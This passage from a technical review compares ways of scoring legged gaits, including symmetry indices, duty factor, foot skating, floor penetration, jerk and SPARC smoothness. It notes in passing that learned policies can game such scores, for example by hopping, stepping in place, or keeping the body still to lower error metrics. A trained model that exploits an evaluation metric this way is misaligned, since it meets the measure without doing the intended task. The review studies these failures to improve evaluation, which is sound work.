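Herzog, Nigg and colleagues (1989), in *Asymmetries in ground reaction force patterns in normal human gait*, showed how severe this problem can become. They recorded 62 people on a force platform, computed the index for 34 variables, and set limits that contained 95% of the values. The limits were ±4% for some variables but exceeded ±13,000% for others. The extreme limits came from variables that were close to zero or that occurred at clearly different moments in the cycle. An index can exceed 200% only if the two sides have opposite signs. For example, peaks of 1.0° and −0.9° differ by 1.9° but average 0.05°, so the index is 3,800%. If the peaks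 are 1.0° and −1.0°, the index is undefined because their average is zero.

The symmetry angle avoids these enormous values because it cannot exceed 100%, and the review credits such measures with overcoming artificial inflation. *Quantifying Asymmetry in Gait* (Alves, Ehrig and colleagues, 2020) disputes this, and the arithmetic supports the objection. Any measure that stays the same when both sides double depends only on their ratio, so it must treat 1° and 2° like 30° and 60°. The symmetry angle is 0.5% for the knees above and 20% for the ankles, almost the same disproportion as before.

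Alves and colleagues therefore multiply their index by a factor that discounts values close to the noise in the data. They tested it on the ground forces of 15 healthy people who walked with and without a crutch on one side. When applied to the whole force curve, the weighted index was the only method they tried that distinguished the two conditions in all three directions of force. For joint angles, a simpler remedy is to divide the difference by the joint's range of motion. A difference of one degree is then 1.7% for a knee with a 60° range and 3.3% for an ankle with a 30° range.

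### Equal peaks and half-cycle symmetry

Equal peaks do not make a walk. In symmetric walking the right leg also repeats the left leg's movement half a cycle later:

x_R(t) = x_L(t − T/2)

where x is a joint angle and T is the duration of the gait cycle. In the hop, by contrast, both legs do the same thing at the same time, so x_R(t) = x_L(t). Their peak angles, stance times and joint powers all match, and a symmetry index based on any of these is 0%.

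A test for half-cycle symmetry shifts the left leg's curve by half a cycle and averages its distance from the right leg's curve. If each hip swings as a sine wave, 20° either side of its middle position, the average distance is 0° for the good walk and about 25° for the hop. It is about 8° for a limp in which both legs make the same movement but the right follows the left after 0.4 s instead of 0.5 s. Comparing the peaks would have given 0% for this limp too.

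Unlike most symmetry indices, the index for step time already reflects when one foot lands relative to the other. In the hop, the time from left contact to right contact is zero and the time back to left contact is 0.5 s, so the index is 200%. But software designed for alternating feet may count the two landings as one and return no step times.

The shuffle and the glide pass both tests because their faults are the same on both sides. The loop repeats the asymmetry of its recorded stride, so an asymmetry of 2%, for example, would be exactly 2% in every cycle, whereas a person's would vary from stride to stride.

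Half-cycle symmetry is a suitable standard for walking, but many natural gaits lack it. *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion* (Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues, 2019) points out that a gallop has a leading foot. Of the six common gaits of four-legged animals, the three used at high speed are often asymmetric. Testing for this symmetry is therefore useful only if the designers know which gait they want.

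### How symmetric are learned gaits?

Abdolhosseini and colleagues measured the symmetry of policies on four simulated tasks. In Walker2D, a simple body moves in a vertical plane. In Walker3D, a humanoid walks to randomly placed targets, and in Stepper, the same humanoid walks on a course of stepping blocks. In Cassie, a model of a two-legged robot imitates a reference motion.

"On Learning Symmetric Locomotion" (Abdolhosseini et al., 2019) compares ordinary training with four ways of encouraging symmetry: adding a mirrored copy of the training experience, penalizing the controller when mirrored situations don't produce mirrored commands, learning half of the gait cycle and mirroring it for the other half, and building the symmetry into the neural network.

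For scoring, they applied the standard symmetry index to the total size of the torques in each leg. They warn that this can mislead, since extra torque at the right hip can offset extra torque at the left knee. They therefore added a phase-portrait index, which compares the position and velocity of a joint on the two sides:

PPI = (1/C) min_s Σ_t (|q_R(t) − q_L(t+s)| + |q̇_R(t) − q̇_L(t+s)|)

The sum runs over the C time steps of a gait cycle. The joint's angle q and velocity q̇ are rescaled to between −1 and 1, and the formula uses the time shift s that gives the best match. Identical movements score 0, and the theoretical maximum is 4. The table lists the torque index (in percent) first and the phase-portrait index second.

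| Training | Walker2D | Walker3D | Stepper | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.97 / 1.06 | 6.36 / 2.16 | no steady gait | 9.27 / 0.49 |
| Mirrored experience | 3.77 / 0.39 | 7.57 / 1.61 | 7.54 / 0.57 | 6.58 / 0.41 |
| Asymmetry penalty | 2.56 / 0.33 | 4.48 / 0.19 | 6.36 / 0.46 | 15.72 / 0.31 |
| Mirrored half cycle | 3.77 / 0.57 | 2.55 / 0.30 | 3.99 / 0.49 | 4.49 / 0.17 |
| Symmetric network | 2.00 / 0.16 | 10.64 / 0.58 | 28.97 / 0.65 | 5.15 / 0.23 |

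Every method improved on ordinary training in the phase-portrait index wherever a comparison was possible, but the torque index often did not show the same improvement. On Walker3D, the symmetric network cut the phase-portrait index from 2.16 to 0.58 but raised the torque index from 6.4% to 10.6%. The asymmetry penalty had the same mixed effect on Cassie. Which policy is more symmetric can therefore depend on the quantity compared, even when both measurements come from the same strides.

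Abdolhosseini and colleagues also thought the gaits from symmetric training looked more natural, but they describe this as a subjective impression and report no ratings.

The phase-portrait index also has a weakness, because its search for the best time shift can hide faults in timing. The hop gets a perfect score of 0 at a shift of zero, and the limp with identical but mistimed leg movements gets the same score at a shift of 0.4 s. Fixing the shift at half a cycle would expose both faults.

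A perfectly symmetric policy that starts in a symmetric pose must send the same commands to both legs, which leaves the body in another symmetric pose, so the policy can never put one foot ahead of the other. In these experiments, training occasionally settled on a hop, but starting the body in a slightly random pose usually prevented this. Even with a random starting pose, a symmetric policy can produce an asymmetric gait, for instance by always keeping the same foot in front.

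### How symmetric are people?

Healthy people walk almost symmetrically, but seldom perfectly so. Ellis puts their typical asymmetry below about 4%. Nguyen and colleagues measured step length asymmetries between −0.5% and 1.6% in ten healthy volunteers walking without feedback, which is at most 3.2% on the standard index.

Forces can differ more between the legs. *Gait adaptations in step length and push-off force during walking* reports the left leg's impulse (force added up over time) as a percentage of the right leg's. The impulse that supports body weight averaged 97.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The impulse that drives the body forward averaged 102.6%, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points. A 10% difference between the legs would be unusual in weight support but ordinary in propulsion.

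A robot with a step time index of exactly 0% walks more evenly than most people, so there is little reason to rate it above one that scores 3%. The limp's index of 40% is far outside the healthy range.

### What asymmetry costs

One argument for treating symmetry as natural is that asymmetric walking takes more energy. Ellis had ten healthy adults walk on a treadmill at 1.25 m/s while a metronome set their pace and a screen showed how uneven their steps were. In the most extreme condition, they tried to make one step 25% slower than they preferred and the other 25% faster. They reached an index of 42%, close to that of the limp. Their metabolic power, after subtracting the power needed to stand, was 80% higher than in symmetric walking at their preferred pace.

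Asymmetry itself accounts for only part of this increase, because unusually fast or slow steps use more energy even when both legs take them. Ellis therefore also compared the uneven gait with the average of two symmetric ones, one with all fast steps and one with all slow steps. The uneven gait used about 31% more energy than that average. The volunteers pushed off less and lost more energy as the next foot landed, and they made up the loss with extra work while standing on one leg. Small asymmetries have little effect, with the same analysis giving an increase of about 0.75% for an index of 1%. Uneven step times also raise energy use in running, according to *Step time asymmetry increases metabolic energy expenditure during running* (2022).

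These volunteers had healthy, nearly symmetric bodies. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with ten people who had walked unevenly since a stroke. With targets on a screen, the group reduced its average step length asymmetry from 18% to 7%, or raised it to 27%. Their metabolic rate was higher than when they walked without targets, by 4.7% when they aimed for equal steps, 4.6% when they kept their usual asymmetry and 6.8% when they exaggerated it. The differences were not statistically significant, but individual results varied so much that the study could have missed a small effect. By comparison, healthy volunteers used 11.6% more energy at an asymmetry of 11% than with even steps.

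One reason may be that equal step lengths do not make the rest of the gait symmetric. In *Persons post-stroke improve step length symmetry by walking asymmetrically*, ground forces still differed between the legs when people evened out their step lengths. *Patterns of asymmetry and energy cost generated from predictive simulations* found a direct trade-off in a body model with weakness on one side. Forcing the step lengths to match made the step times less equal and raised the cost of transport by 1% to 4%, changes that a measure of step length alone would miss.

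Healthy people also give up symmetry when one leg cannot move normally. Browne, Smock and Roemmich (2020), in *The human preference for symmetric walking often disappears*, required volunteers to take much shorter or longer steps than usual with one leg. The volunteers could have matched those steps with the other leg, but this took more energy than walking unevenly, and most chose the uneven gait. Under a milder constraint their responses varied more, though most still walked asymmetrically. Ellis suspects that an uneven gait may also be the best one for people whose bodies are asymmetric, and warns against making symmetry the goal of their rehabilitation.

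A step time index of 40% is good evidence of a degenerate gait in a simulated robot with identical legs walking straight ahead on level ground, because neither the body nor the task requires uneven step times. A real robot with a worn knee motor or a load on one side is more like the volunteers with a constrained leg. Forcing its steps to match could increase its energy use and overload the weaker joint.

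## Foot-contact patterns

Foot-contact measures describe when each foot is on the ground, where it lands and whether it stays there. They can therefore detect shuffling and gliding, which symmetry measures miss.

### Timing and placement

The duty factor is the fraction of the gait cycle that a foot spends on the ground. Relative phase is the delay between a reference foot landing and another foot landing, also as a fraction of the cycle. The good walk has a cycle of 1.0 s. If each foot stays down for 0.6 s, the duty factor is 0.6. The right foot lands 0.5 s after the left, so their relative phase is 0.5.

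Double support is the part of the cycle in which both feet are on the ground. When the feet land half a cycle apart, it equals 2β − 1, where β is the duty factor. The good walk, with β = 0.6 and a 1 s cycle, therefore has 20% double support, in two periods of 0.1 s. A negative value means that both feet are off the ground for that share of the cycle.

Step width is the sideways distance between successive foot placements. In *RoboMoCap* (2026), a set of motion capture recordings of 14 people, the median was 14.4 cm over 32,582 forward steps and slightly less when people turned or carried something. Foot clearance is the height of the swinging foot above the ground. Some researchers report its maximum and others its minimum in mid-swing, and the two values can differ by several centimetres.

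### Hildebrand's diagrams

The zoologist Milton Hildebrand classified the gaits of four-legged animals by plotting them on a graph. The version in *Symmetrical Gaits of Dogs in Relation to Body Build* (Hildebrand, 1968) has the duty factor of the hind feet on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the phase, which is how long after the hind foot the forefoot on the same side lands. *Support polygons and symmetrical gaits in mammals* (Cartmill et al., 2002) compares the animal to two people in a horse costume. The duty factor describes how each person steps, and the phase describes how far the person in front lags behind the one at the back.

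The table combines ranges from McMahon's *The Role of Compliance in Mammalian Running Gaits* with phases from *Work minimization accounts for footfall phasing in slow quadrupedal gaits*. The duty factor for the bound assumes that fore and hind contacts last equally long.

| Gait | Duty factor | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, two legs | Above 0.5 | Left and right 50% apart |
| Run, two legs | Usually below 0.5 | Left and right 50% apart |
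| Walk, four legs | Above 0.5 | Forefoot 25% after hind foot on the same side |
| Trot | 0.3 to 0.5 | Forefoot 50% after hind foot on the same side |
| Pace | 0.3 to 0.5 | Both feet on one side together |
| Bound | Below 0.5 | Hind feet together, then forefeet together |

Measured gaits mostly fit these ranges. *A Review of Biomechanical Gait Classification* (Clayton and Hobbs, 2019) gives duty factors of 0.35 to 0.42 for the collected trot of dressage horses, and *Spinal control of locomotion before and after spinal cord injury* gives 0.43 for trotting rats. But the western pleasure jog, a very slow trot, has duty factors above 0.6 and no time in the air.

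Hildebrand's 1968 graph contains 207 measurements from 28 dog breeds, so it can also serve as a normal range. A robot dog whose gait falls far from all of these measurements moves in a way dogs rarely do. Small distances matter less. According to *Human Quadrupeds, Primate Quadrupedalism, and Uner Tan Syndrome*, Hildebrand divided the phase axis into eighths partly because the smallest difference a trained observer can see is about 10 to 15 percentage points.

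The graph is designed for gaits in which the left and right feet land half a cycle apart, but in a bound they land together. If the forefeet land half a cycle after the hind feet, the phase on each side is 50%, and the bound appears on the graph as a trot. Hildebrand drew a separate graph for such gaits in *Analysis of Asymmetrical Gaits* (1977), based on the delay between the hind pair and the fore pair.

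Contact timing also does not determine how the body moves over the feet. Lee and Harris (2018), in *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion*, point out that some birds run with duty factors above 0.5 and never leave the ground. People can do this too. When a runner in McMahon's review bent the knees more than usual, the time in the air fell from 25.2% of the cycle to 6.9%, and with still more bend it disappeared. The centre of mass was still lowest at mid-stance, as in running, whereas in walking it is highest there. A humanoid that keeps its knees bent may therefore have running mechanics even when its duty factor is typical of walking.

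### Comparing bodies of different size

The duty factor falls as speed rises, and an adult's strolling speed may be close to a run for a small robot. The Froude number, v²/(gh), accounts for this difference in size. As a walker's hip passes over the supporting foot, it follows an arc with a radius of about the hip height h. Staying on that arc at speed v requires a downward acceleration of v²/h, and gravity can provide at most g. The Froude number is the ratio of the required acceleration to g, so a stiff-legged walker would leave the ground at a value of 1.

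People change to a run well before that, at measured speeds of 1.89 to 2.16 m/s, or Froude numbers of 0.40 to 0.53 for a hip height of 0.9 m. A robot with hips at 0.6 m reaches the same Froude numbers at 1.54 to 1.76 m/s, and its walk at 1.0 m/s is best compared with an adult's at 1.22 m/s. The match is imperfect at higher speeds. Lee and Harris report that four-legged animals of all sizes change from a walk to a trot at a similar relative speed, but that larger ones keep trotting to higher relative speeds before they gallop.

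### What counts as contact

A simulator or a force plate records the force under each foot, and the researcher chooses how much force counts as contact. Animations and most videos include no force data, so researchers infer contact from the foot's position. Izadpanah, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models are Excellent Motion Models*, count a foot as in contact when it is at most 5 cm above the floor and moves up or down at no more than 20 cm/s. They also report results for height limits of up to 15 cm.

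The choice of contact rule can change every number in this section. Suppose a foot in the good walk takes 0.05 s to rise above 5 cm and another 0.05 s to come back down to the ground from that height. A rule that counts any foot below 5 cm as in contact lengthens the measured stance from 0.6 s to 0.7 s. The duty factor rises to 0.7, and double support doubles from 20% to 40%. If the foot moves forward at an average of 1 m/s during the extra 0.1 s, its measured sliding speed averages 14 cm/s over the stance, although it never slid. A high force threshold has the opposite effect on timing because it excludes the lightly loaded start and end of each stance.

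The shuffle is the extreme case because, if its soles rise only 5 mm, they satisfy both of Izadpanah and colleagues' conditions throughout the cycle. The duty factor becomes 1.0 and the whole swing counts as sliding. Since each foot must keep up with the body, its average sliding speed is 1.0 m/s. A force threshold would give the same feet a duty factor of 0.6 and no sliding.

Combining height with speed helps, but some error remains. *RoboMoCap* calibrated such a rule on recorded people and compared its results with contacts from markers on their soles. Even for the recorded movement, agreement was 93.6%. *FOCUS* (2026) notes that a force threshold on a real robot classifies the whole foot as either in contact or not, which is too coarse when only the toe touches or the foot slips. The survey *Human Motion Generation* (2023) found no standard measure or threshold, and the values in use still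 differ.

### Sliding

The most direct measure of foot skating is the foot's average horizontal speed during contact. The glide scores 0.1 m/s, or 6 cm in each 0.6 s stance. A good gait can score above zero. The people recorded in *RoboMoCap* scored 0.044 m/s, probably in part because the tracked joints move as the foot rolls from heel to toe.

Another common measure, the skating ratio, is the share of contact frames in which the foot exceeds a speed limit. *AnimateCanvas* (2026) sets the limit at 0.3 m/s, while *RoboMoCap* uses 0.1 m/s to judge retargeted motion. A foot gliding steadily at 0.1 m/s gets a perfect 0% under both limits, but at 0.11 m/s it would score 100% under the *RoboMoCap* limit and still 0% under the *AnimateCanvas* one. The direction of the scale also varies. In *Unleashing Guidance Without Classifiers for Human-Object Interaction Animation* (2026), a higher foot-skating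 ratio means less sliding.

A limit can also come from data. *SlipSense* (2026) collected a legged robot's foot speeds during stable contact and set the limit at the 99.5th percentile, so about one normal frame in 200 exceeds it.

To soften the cut-off in height, *Generating Continual Human Motion in Diverse 3D Scenes* (2023) multiplies the foot's speed by

2 − 2^(h/H)

where h is the foot's height and H is 2.5 cm. The weight is 1 on the floor, 0.59 at half that height and 0 at 2.5 cm, so a small error in height changes the result only slightly.

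Software can remove much of the measured sliding after the motion is generated. *UniMate* (2026), which animates skeletons of many shapes, tested foot locking, a correction that pins a foot in place while the program detects contact. This reduced the skating ratio from 0.107 to 0.023. Sliding was zero by construction during detected contacts, and the remainder came mostly from frames where the foot was near the ground but the program had not detected contact.

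Izadpanah and colleagues warn that a motion model can also achieve low errors by keeping the body almost still when the instruction was to do something.

### Penetration and floating

Floor penetration is how far a foot is below the ground, max(0, −z), where z is the foot's height. Physics simulators largely prevent it, so it matters mainly for animations and for the reference motions that policies learn from. Researchers report the average depth, the greatest depth or the share of frames affected, and these measures can rank methods differently. *RoboMoCap* compared methods of retargeting human movement to a Unitree G1. GMR, Araújo and colleagues' method, put part of the robot more than 5 mm below the floor in 72.5% of frames, with a maximum depth of 6.8 cm. PHC did so in 20.9% of frames, but its maximum depth was 37.1 cm.

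Raising the whole body stops the feet from penetrating the floor but leaves the body floating. *Optimal-state Dynamics Estimation for Physics-based Human Motion Capture from Videos* (2024) found that a competing method had the lowest penetration because its figures mostly hovered above the ground. The paper therefore added the average vertical distance between foot and floor during contact, which measures both penetration and floating. *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills* (2026) also reports floating separately.

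### Agreement with a reference

If a reference motion exists, its contacts can serve as the correct answer. The usual score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the time when both motions have the foot on the ground, FP the time when only the tested motion does, and FN the time when only the reference does. If a policy copies the good walk but lands and lifts each foot 0.1 s late, TP is 0.5 s, FP and FN are 0.1 s each, and F1 is 83%.

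This score needs a baseline, because a foot that never leaves the ground still scores 75%, with a TP of 0.6 s, an FP of 0.4 s and an FN of zero. *RoboMoCap* tested four methods that reconstruct a person's movement from head-mounted or hand-held sensors, and three of them scored between 68% and 75%. It is hard to tell how much those methods detected without knowing the share of time that the recorded feet spent on the ground.

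### Physical Foot Contact

Dancers slide their feet on purpose, so a skating measure would penalize good dancing. Tseng and colleagues (2022), in *EDGE*, therefore proposed the Physical Foot Contact score for a system that generates dances from music. It rests on the assumption that a body can accelerate horizontally or upwards only by pushing against a foot that is standing still. In every frame, then, either at least one foot should be still or the body should not be accelerating:

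PFC = (1 / (N · a_max)) Σ ‖a‖ · ‖v_L‖ · ‖v_R‖

The sum runs over N frames. The vector a is the acceleration of the centre of mass with any downward component set to zero, a_max is its largest magnitude in the clip, and v_L and v_R are the velocities of the feet. The product is zero whenever one foot is still, however fast the other moves. Lower scores are better, and the formula needs no contact threshold. Recorded dances scored 1.33 and those from *EDGE* scored 1.54. When the system was trained without a term for consistent contacts, its score rose to 3.08.

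The assumption does not always hold. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that friction under a sliding foot can accelerate the body, and that the score fails when the hands bear weight, as in gymnastics. Upward acceleration does not require grip, since a skater can push up from a gliding skate. The dance data also lacked body masses, so the team used the acceleration of the root joint, at the pelvis, instead of that of the centre of mass. This could create false errors in a hop or a run, because the centre of mass of an airborne body accelerates only downwards, but the pelvis can speed up or slow down as the legs swing.

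Later versions change the formula. *PhysiInter* (2025) multiplies the two foot speeds by the root's acceleration without dividing by the maximum. *Movens-Zero* (2026) uses a related score to filter human movement before training humanoids on it. It computes the score over windows of 0.3 s and keeps the worst score, so that averaging over a longer period does not hide a short slide.

### Contact timing as a reward

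Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, turned contact timing into a training reward for the Cassie robot. A clock φ runs from 0 to 1 in each gait cycle. While a foot should be in swing, the reward penalizes force on it, and while it should be in stance, the reward penalizes its speed:

R = −Σ [swing(φ + θ) · q_force + stance(φ + θ) · q_speed]

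The sum covers both feet. The functions swing and stance give the probability that the foot should be in that phase, so the change between phases is gradual. Each foot has its own offset θ. Offsets half a cycle apart produce walking or running, depending on the length of the swing, and equal offsets produce hopping. The policy receives the clock as an input so that it can match its steps to the cycle. The team used this method to train Cassie to walk, run, hop, gallop and skip without any reference motion.

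The contact terms depend only on the force and speed of the two feet. A foot that swings 5 mm above the floor has no force on it and gets the same reward as one that swings at 5 cm. A clock set to a 1.0 s cycle would prevent the shuffle's five steps a second but would still allow two low steps a second. These terms don't affect how far the trunk leans or whether the feet cross. The penalty for slow sliding is also small. In the version for several gaits, q_speed is roughly 1 − exp(−2v²), so the glide's 0.1 m/s incurs only 2% of the maximum penalty.

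Siekmann and colleagues therefore added terms for body orientation, torque, pelvis acceleration and abrupt commands, and one to encourage symmetry. These terms were not enough when a single policy had to switch between gaits. Some policies walked asymmetrically or stuttered when commanded to hop, until the team also penalized the distance between the feet.

### Stepping in place and walking the catwalk

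A clock that never stops requires steps even when the robot should stand still, so Siekmann and colleagues needed a further term to make Cassie stand. *HWC-Loco* (Lin, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that several earlier humanoid policies kept a fixed step frequency at every speed, and that some kept stepping in place at a commanded speed of zero. The paper's own policy, trained to match human recordings, stands still at 0 m/s and changes both stride length and step frequency as it speeds up.

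A robot that steps in place when commanded to stand still can have a duty factor of 0.6, a phase of 0.5, and no sliding or penetration. Cost of transport doesn't help because it is undefined at zero speed. Only a comparison with the command can show that the robot should not be stepping. In other settings, the same behaviour is a skill. Dressage riders train horses to perform the piaffe, which has the diagonal timing of a trot but hardly moves forward.

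Step width can mislead in the other direction. Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026), in *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows*, trained a Booster K1 humanoid to copy a catwalk from video. The learned gait had step widths of −0.8 to 1.8 cm (negative when one foot crossed in front of the other), compared with 5.1 to 11.4 cm for the robot's standard walk. With the learned gait, the robot completed all 20 trials of about 23 steps without falling.

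Those figures come from only 23 catwalk steps and 12 standard ones, but the two ranges are far apart. Suppose naturalness were scored by distance from the human median of 14.4 cm. The catwalk would score lower than the standard gait, even after scaling for the robot's size, although its movement came from a person. A policy that crossed its feet because it could not balance would score just as low. Step width can show that a gait is unusual, but whether that is a fault depends on what the designers wanted.

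### Contact measures on the five test gaits

The table uses a force threshold and a speed of 1.0 m/s. The assumed duty factor is 0.6 for every walking gait. The hop has the same duty factor because it is airborne for 0.2 s of each 0.5 s cycle.

| Gait | Duty factor | Phase | Periods of double support | Sliding speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good walk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 s and 0.1 s | 0 |
| Limp | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 s and 0 s | 0 |
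| Shuffle | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 s and 0.04 s | 0 |
| Hop | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 s | 0 |
| Glide | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 s and 0.1 s | 0.1 m/s |
| Loop | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 s and 0.1 s | 0 |

The duty factor is the same in every row. The limp's total double support is also normal, at 20% of the cycle, but all of it falls in one of the two periods. Both the limp and the hop can be detected from phase. The hop is an exception to the rule that a biped with a duty factor above 0.5 never leaves the ground, because the rule assumes alternating feet.

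The shuffle's foot contacts match those of the good walk when expressed as fractions of the gait cycle. Only its low foot clearance and short cycle distinguish it, unless a height-based contact rule misclassifies its swing as sliding.

The glide is the only gait with a sliding speed above zero, and ideally the only one with a Physical Foot Contact score above zero. *EgoGen* (2024) uses a less sensitive contact score, in which 1 is perfect and the slowest point on the body can move at up to 0.075 before the score falls. If that figure is in metres per second, the glide still scores about 0.98.

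At 1.0 m/s the loop passes every test in the table. At 1.5 m/s all its contact times shrink in proportion, so its duty factor stays at 0.6, whereas a person's would fall. Its step widths also repeat exactly every cycle, while those in *RoboMoCap* vary substantially even during plain forward walking.

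## Jerk and smoothness

A robot can land its feet at the right times and places while its knees shake. Researchers detect such shaking with measures of smoothness, and most of these use jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Jerk is the third derivative of position with respect to time. The usual summary of a recording of duration T is the root mean square:

J_RMS = √( (1/T) ∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt )

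Jerk is in m/s³ if x is the position of a point on the body, and in degrees or radians per second cubed if x is a joint angle. Izadpanah and colleagues average the jerk of the wrists, ankles, head and pelvis. They also compute jerk relative to the body's root, which leaves out the root's own jerk.

### Why jerk is sensitive to shaking

For a joint angle that follows a sine wave, A sin(2πft), the root-mean-square (RMS) jerk is A(2πf)³/√2. It is proportional to the amplitude A and to the cube of the frequency f, so doubling the frequency multiplies jerk by eight. A joint that swings 30° either side of its middle position once a second has an RMS jerk of about 5,300 deg/s³. At twice a second, the RMS jerk is about 42,000 deg/s³.

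A half-degree tremor at 10 Hz added to the slower swing would have a sixtieth of the swing's amplitude but about 17 times its jerk. Measuring jerk should therefore easily reveal the fast leg vibration that both Escontrela's and Fu's teams saw in their simulated robots.

Measurement errors also change quickly, so they inflate jerk in the same way. *OMG* (2026), which generates motion for humanoid robots, computes jerk from four successive frames:

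j = (x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁) · F³

where F is the number of frames per second. Suppose a sensor records the 1 Hz swing at 200 frames per second, with an independent error of 0.1° (standard deviation) in each frame. The squares of the four coefficients add up to 20, so the error in the bracket is 0.1° × √20, or 0.45°. Multiplying by 200³ gives about 3.6 million deg/s³, nearly 700 times the true jerk.

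Filtering removes most of this error, but the result depends on the filter. An ideal filter that blocks everything above 20 Hz would leave about 34,000 deg/s³ of noise, six times the jerk of the swing. A 6 Hz cut-off would leave only about 500 deg/s³, but it would also remove the 10 Hz tremor. Jerk values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used similar sensors, frame rates and filters.

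### Removing duration and amplitude

Raw jerk also rises when someone makes the same movement faster, even if it is just as smooth. Hogan and Sternad (2009), in *Sensitivity of smoothness measures to movement duration, Amplitude, and Arrests*, showed that jerk measures with physical units vary counterintuitively with smoothness, whereas a dimensionless one correctly quantifies common faults. Melendez-Calderon, Shirota and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Estimating Movement Smoothness From Inertial Measurement Units*, give a striking example from a stroke patient's arm movements over 30 training sessions. Root-mean-square jerk indicated that training had made the movements less smooth, and mean absolute jerk indicated no effect. A third measure, log dimensionless jerk, indicated an improvement:

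LDLJ = −ln( (T³ / v_peak²) ∫ |d²v/dt²|² dt )

Here v is velocity, v_peak is the highest speed and T is the duration of the movement. Values closer to zero mean smoother movement. The result stays the same if the same movement is done in half the time. The integral becomes 32 times as large, because squared jerk is 64 times as large but lasts half as long, while T³ falls to an eighth and 1/v_peak² to a quarter. *On the analysis of movement smoothness* (Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues, 2015) gives the exponent of T as 5, but the units cancel only if it is 3.

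The measure was developed for movements that start and stop, such as reaching for a cup, for which healthy people score about −6. Walking is rhythmic, and the score of a rhythmic movement depends on how many cycles are scored together. One cycle of a sine wave scores −6.7, whatever its size or speed, but ten cycles treated as one movement score −15.9, although each is just as smooth. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a rhythmic movement into meaningful parts, scoring each part and averaging the scores.

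They prefer another measure, the spectral arc length or SPARC, which is less sensitive to noise because it needs only speed and no higher derivatives. It uses the frequency spectrum of the speed profile:

SPARC = −∫₀^ω_c √( (1/ω_c)² + (dV̂/dω)² ) dω

V̂(ω) is the strength of frequency ω divided by the strength at zero frequency. The cut-off ω_c is the frequency above which V̂ stays below a chosen threshold, up to a fixed maximum. The integral is the length of the spectrum's curve. A single smooth rise and fall in speed gives a short curve. Stops and restarts add ripples that lengthen the curve and make the score more negative. Healthy reaching movements score about −1.6.

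Balasubramanian and colleagues found that noise could badly distort log dimensionless jerk even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, while SPARC remained reliable at ratios as low as 10. According to the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, later studies of reaching after a stroke also favour SPARC.

The evidence for walking is weaker. Beck, Herman and colleagues (2018), in *SPARC*, attached a sensor to the lower backs of 101 people with Parkinson's disease and 39 healthy older adults. The scores they computed from acceleration averaged −5.17 for the healthy group, −6.11 for patients on medication and −6.74 for the same patients off it. However, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues argue that SPARC is valid only for velocity, because zero acceleration can mean either a pause or steady movement. The scores Beck and colleagues computed from angular velocity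 differed less, at −4.87 for the healthy group, −5.00 on medication and −5.43 off it. Only the off-medication scores differed significantly from the healthy ones.

### Smooth commands and smooth movement

In robot training, "smoothness" often refers to the policy's commands. A common reward term, the action-rate penalty, is proportional to

‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

where a_t is the vector of commands at time step t. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning tends to exploit high-frequency signals to earn reward, and that penalizing changes in the commands is the prevailing remedy. It notes that designers have to tune the penalty by hand. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) turns it into a bounded bonus, which is largest when a command doesn't change.

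If the commands are target angles and the joints follow them exactly, the action rate measures joint speed rather than jerk, so a fast swing is penalized even if it is perfectly smooth. The value also depends on how often the policy issues commands. A target that moves at 1 rad/s changes by 0.02 rad per step at 50 Hz but by 0.01 rad at 100 Hz, so the squared penalty per step is a quarter as large at 100 Hz.

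A second-order penalty compares successive changes instead. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to penalize abrupt reversals heavily and large movements at a constant rate only lightly. This term affected more than the gait's smoothness. When the researchers undid this change alone, one of three training runs ended with the robot rolling on its wheels and the other two collapsed.

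Real joints do not follow commands exactly. The joint controller and the limb's inertia can smooth out a jittery command, and a foot can slam into the floor even when the command is steady. A low action rate alone therefore does not establish that the body moves smoothly, so it is useful to measure both the commands and the movement. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports action rate and joint acceleration separately. Adding a second-order penalty to the usual first-order one reduced both, so smoother commands can go along with smoother movement.

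*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes action rate and squared joint acceleration in training, with weights of 0.1 and 0.00000025 respectively. The weights differ so much partly because the quantities have different units, so comparing them does not reveal which penalty matters more. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) uses the name "jerk" for the change in joint velocity from one step to the next, which corresponds to acceleration rather than jerk.

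### Seven measures on a real robot

In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) combined jerk with other measures to evaluate a trotting Unitree Go2. Their method uses language models to write reward functions and revise them based on descriptions of videos of the resulting gaits. They trained the policy in simulation, then computed seven measures from the real robot's foot forces and joint angles.

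| Measure | Definition | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Contact smoothness | 1 / (1 + mean slope of the foot-force signal) | Higher means gentler contact |
| Joint jerk | Root-mean-square jerk of the joint angles | Lower means less abrupt movement |
| Joint-motion magnitude | Root-mean-square angular velocity of the joints | Does not establish energy efficiency |
| Stride frequency | Strides per second | Neither high nor low is better in itself |
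| Cadence entropy | −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of stride times in each bin | Lower means more regular strides |
| Phase consistency | Stability of the timing between diagonal legs, from 0 to 1 | Higher means less drift |
| Diagonal phase offset | Average delay between diagonal legs, in degrees | 0° in an ideal trot |

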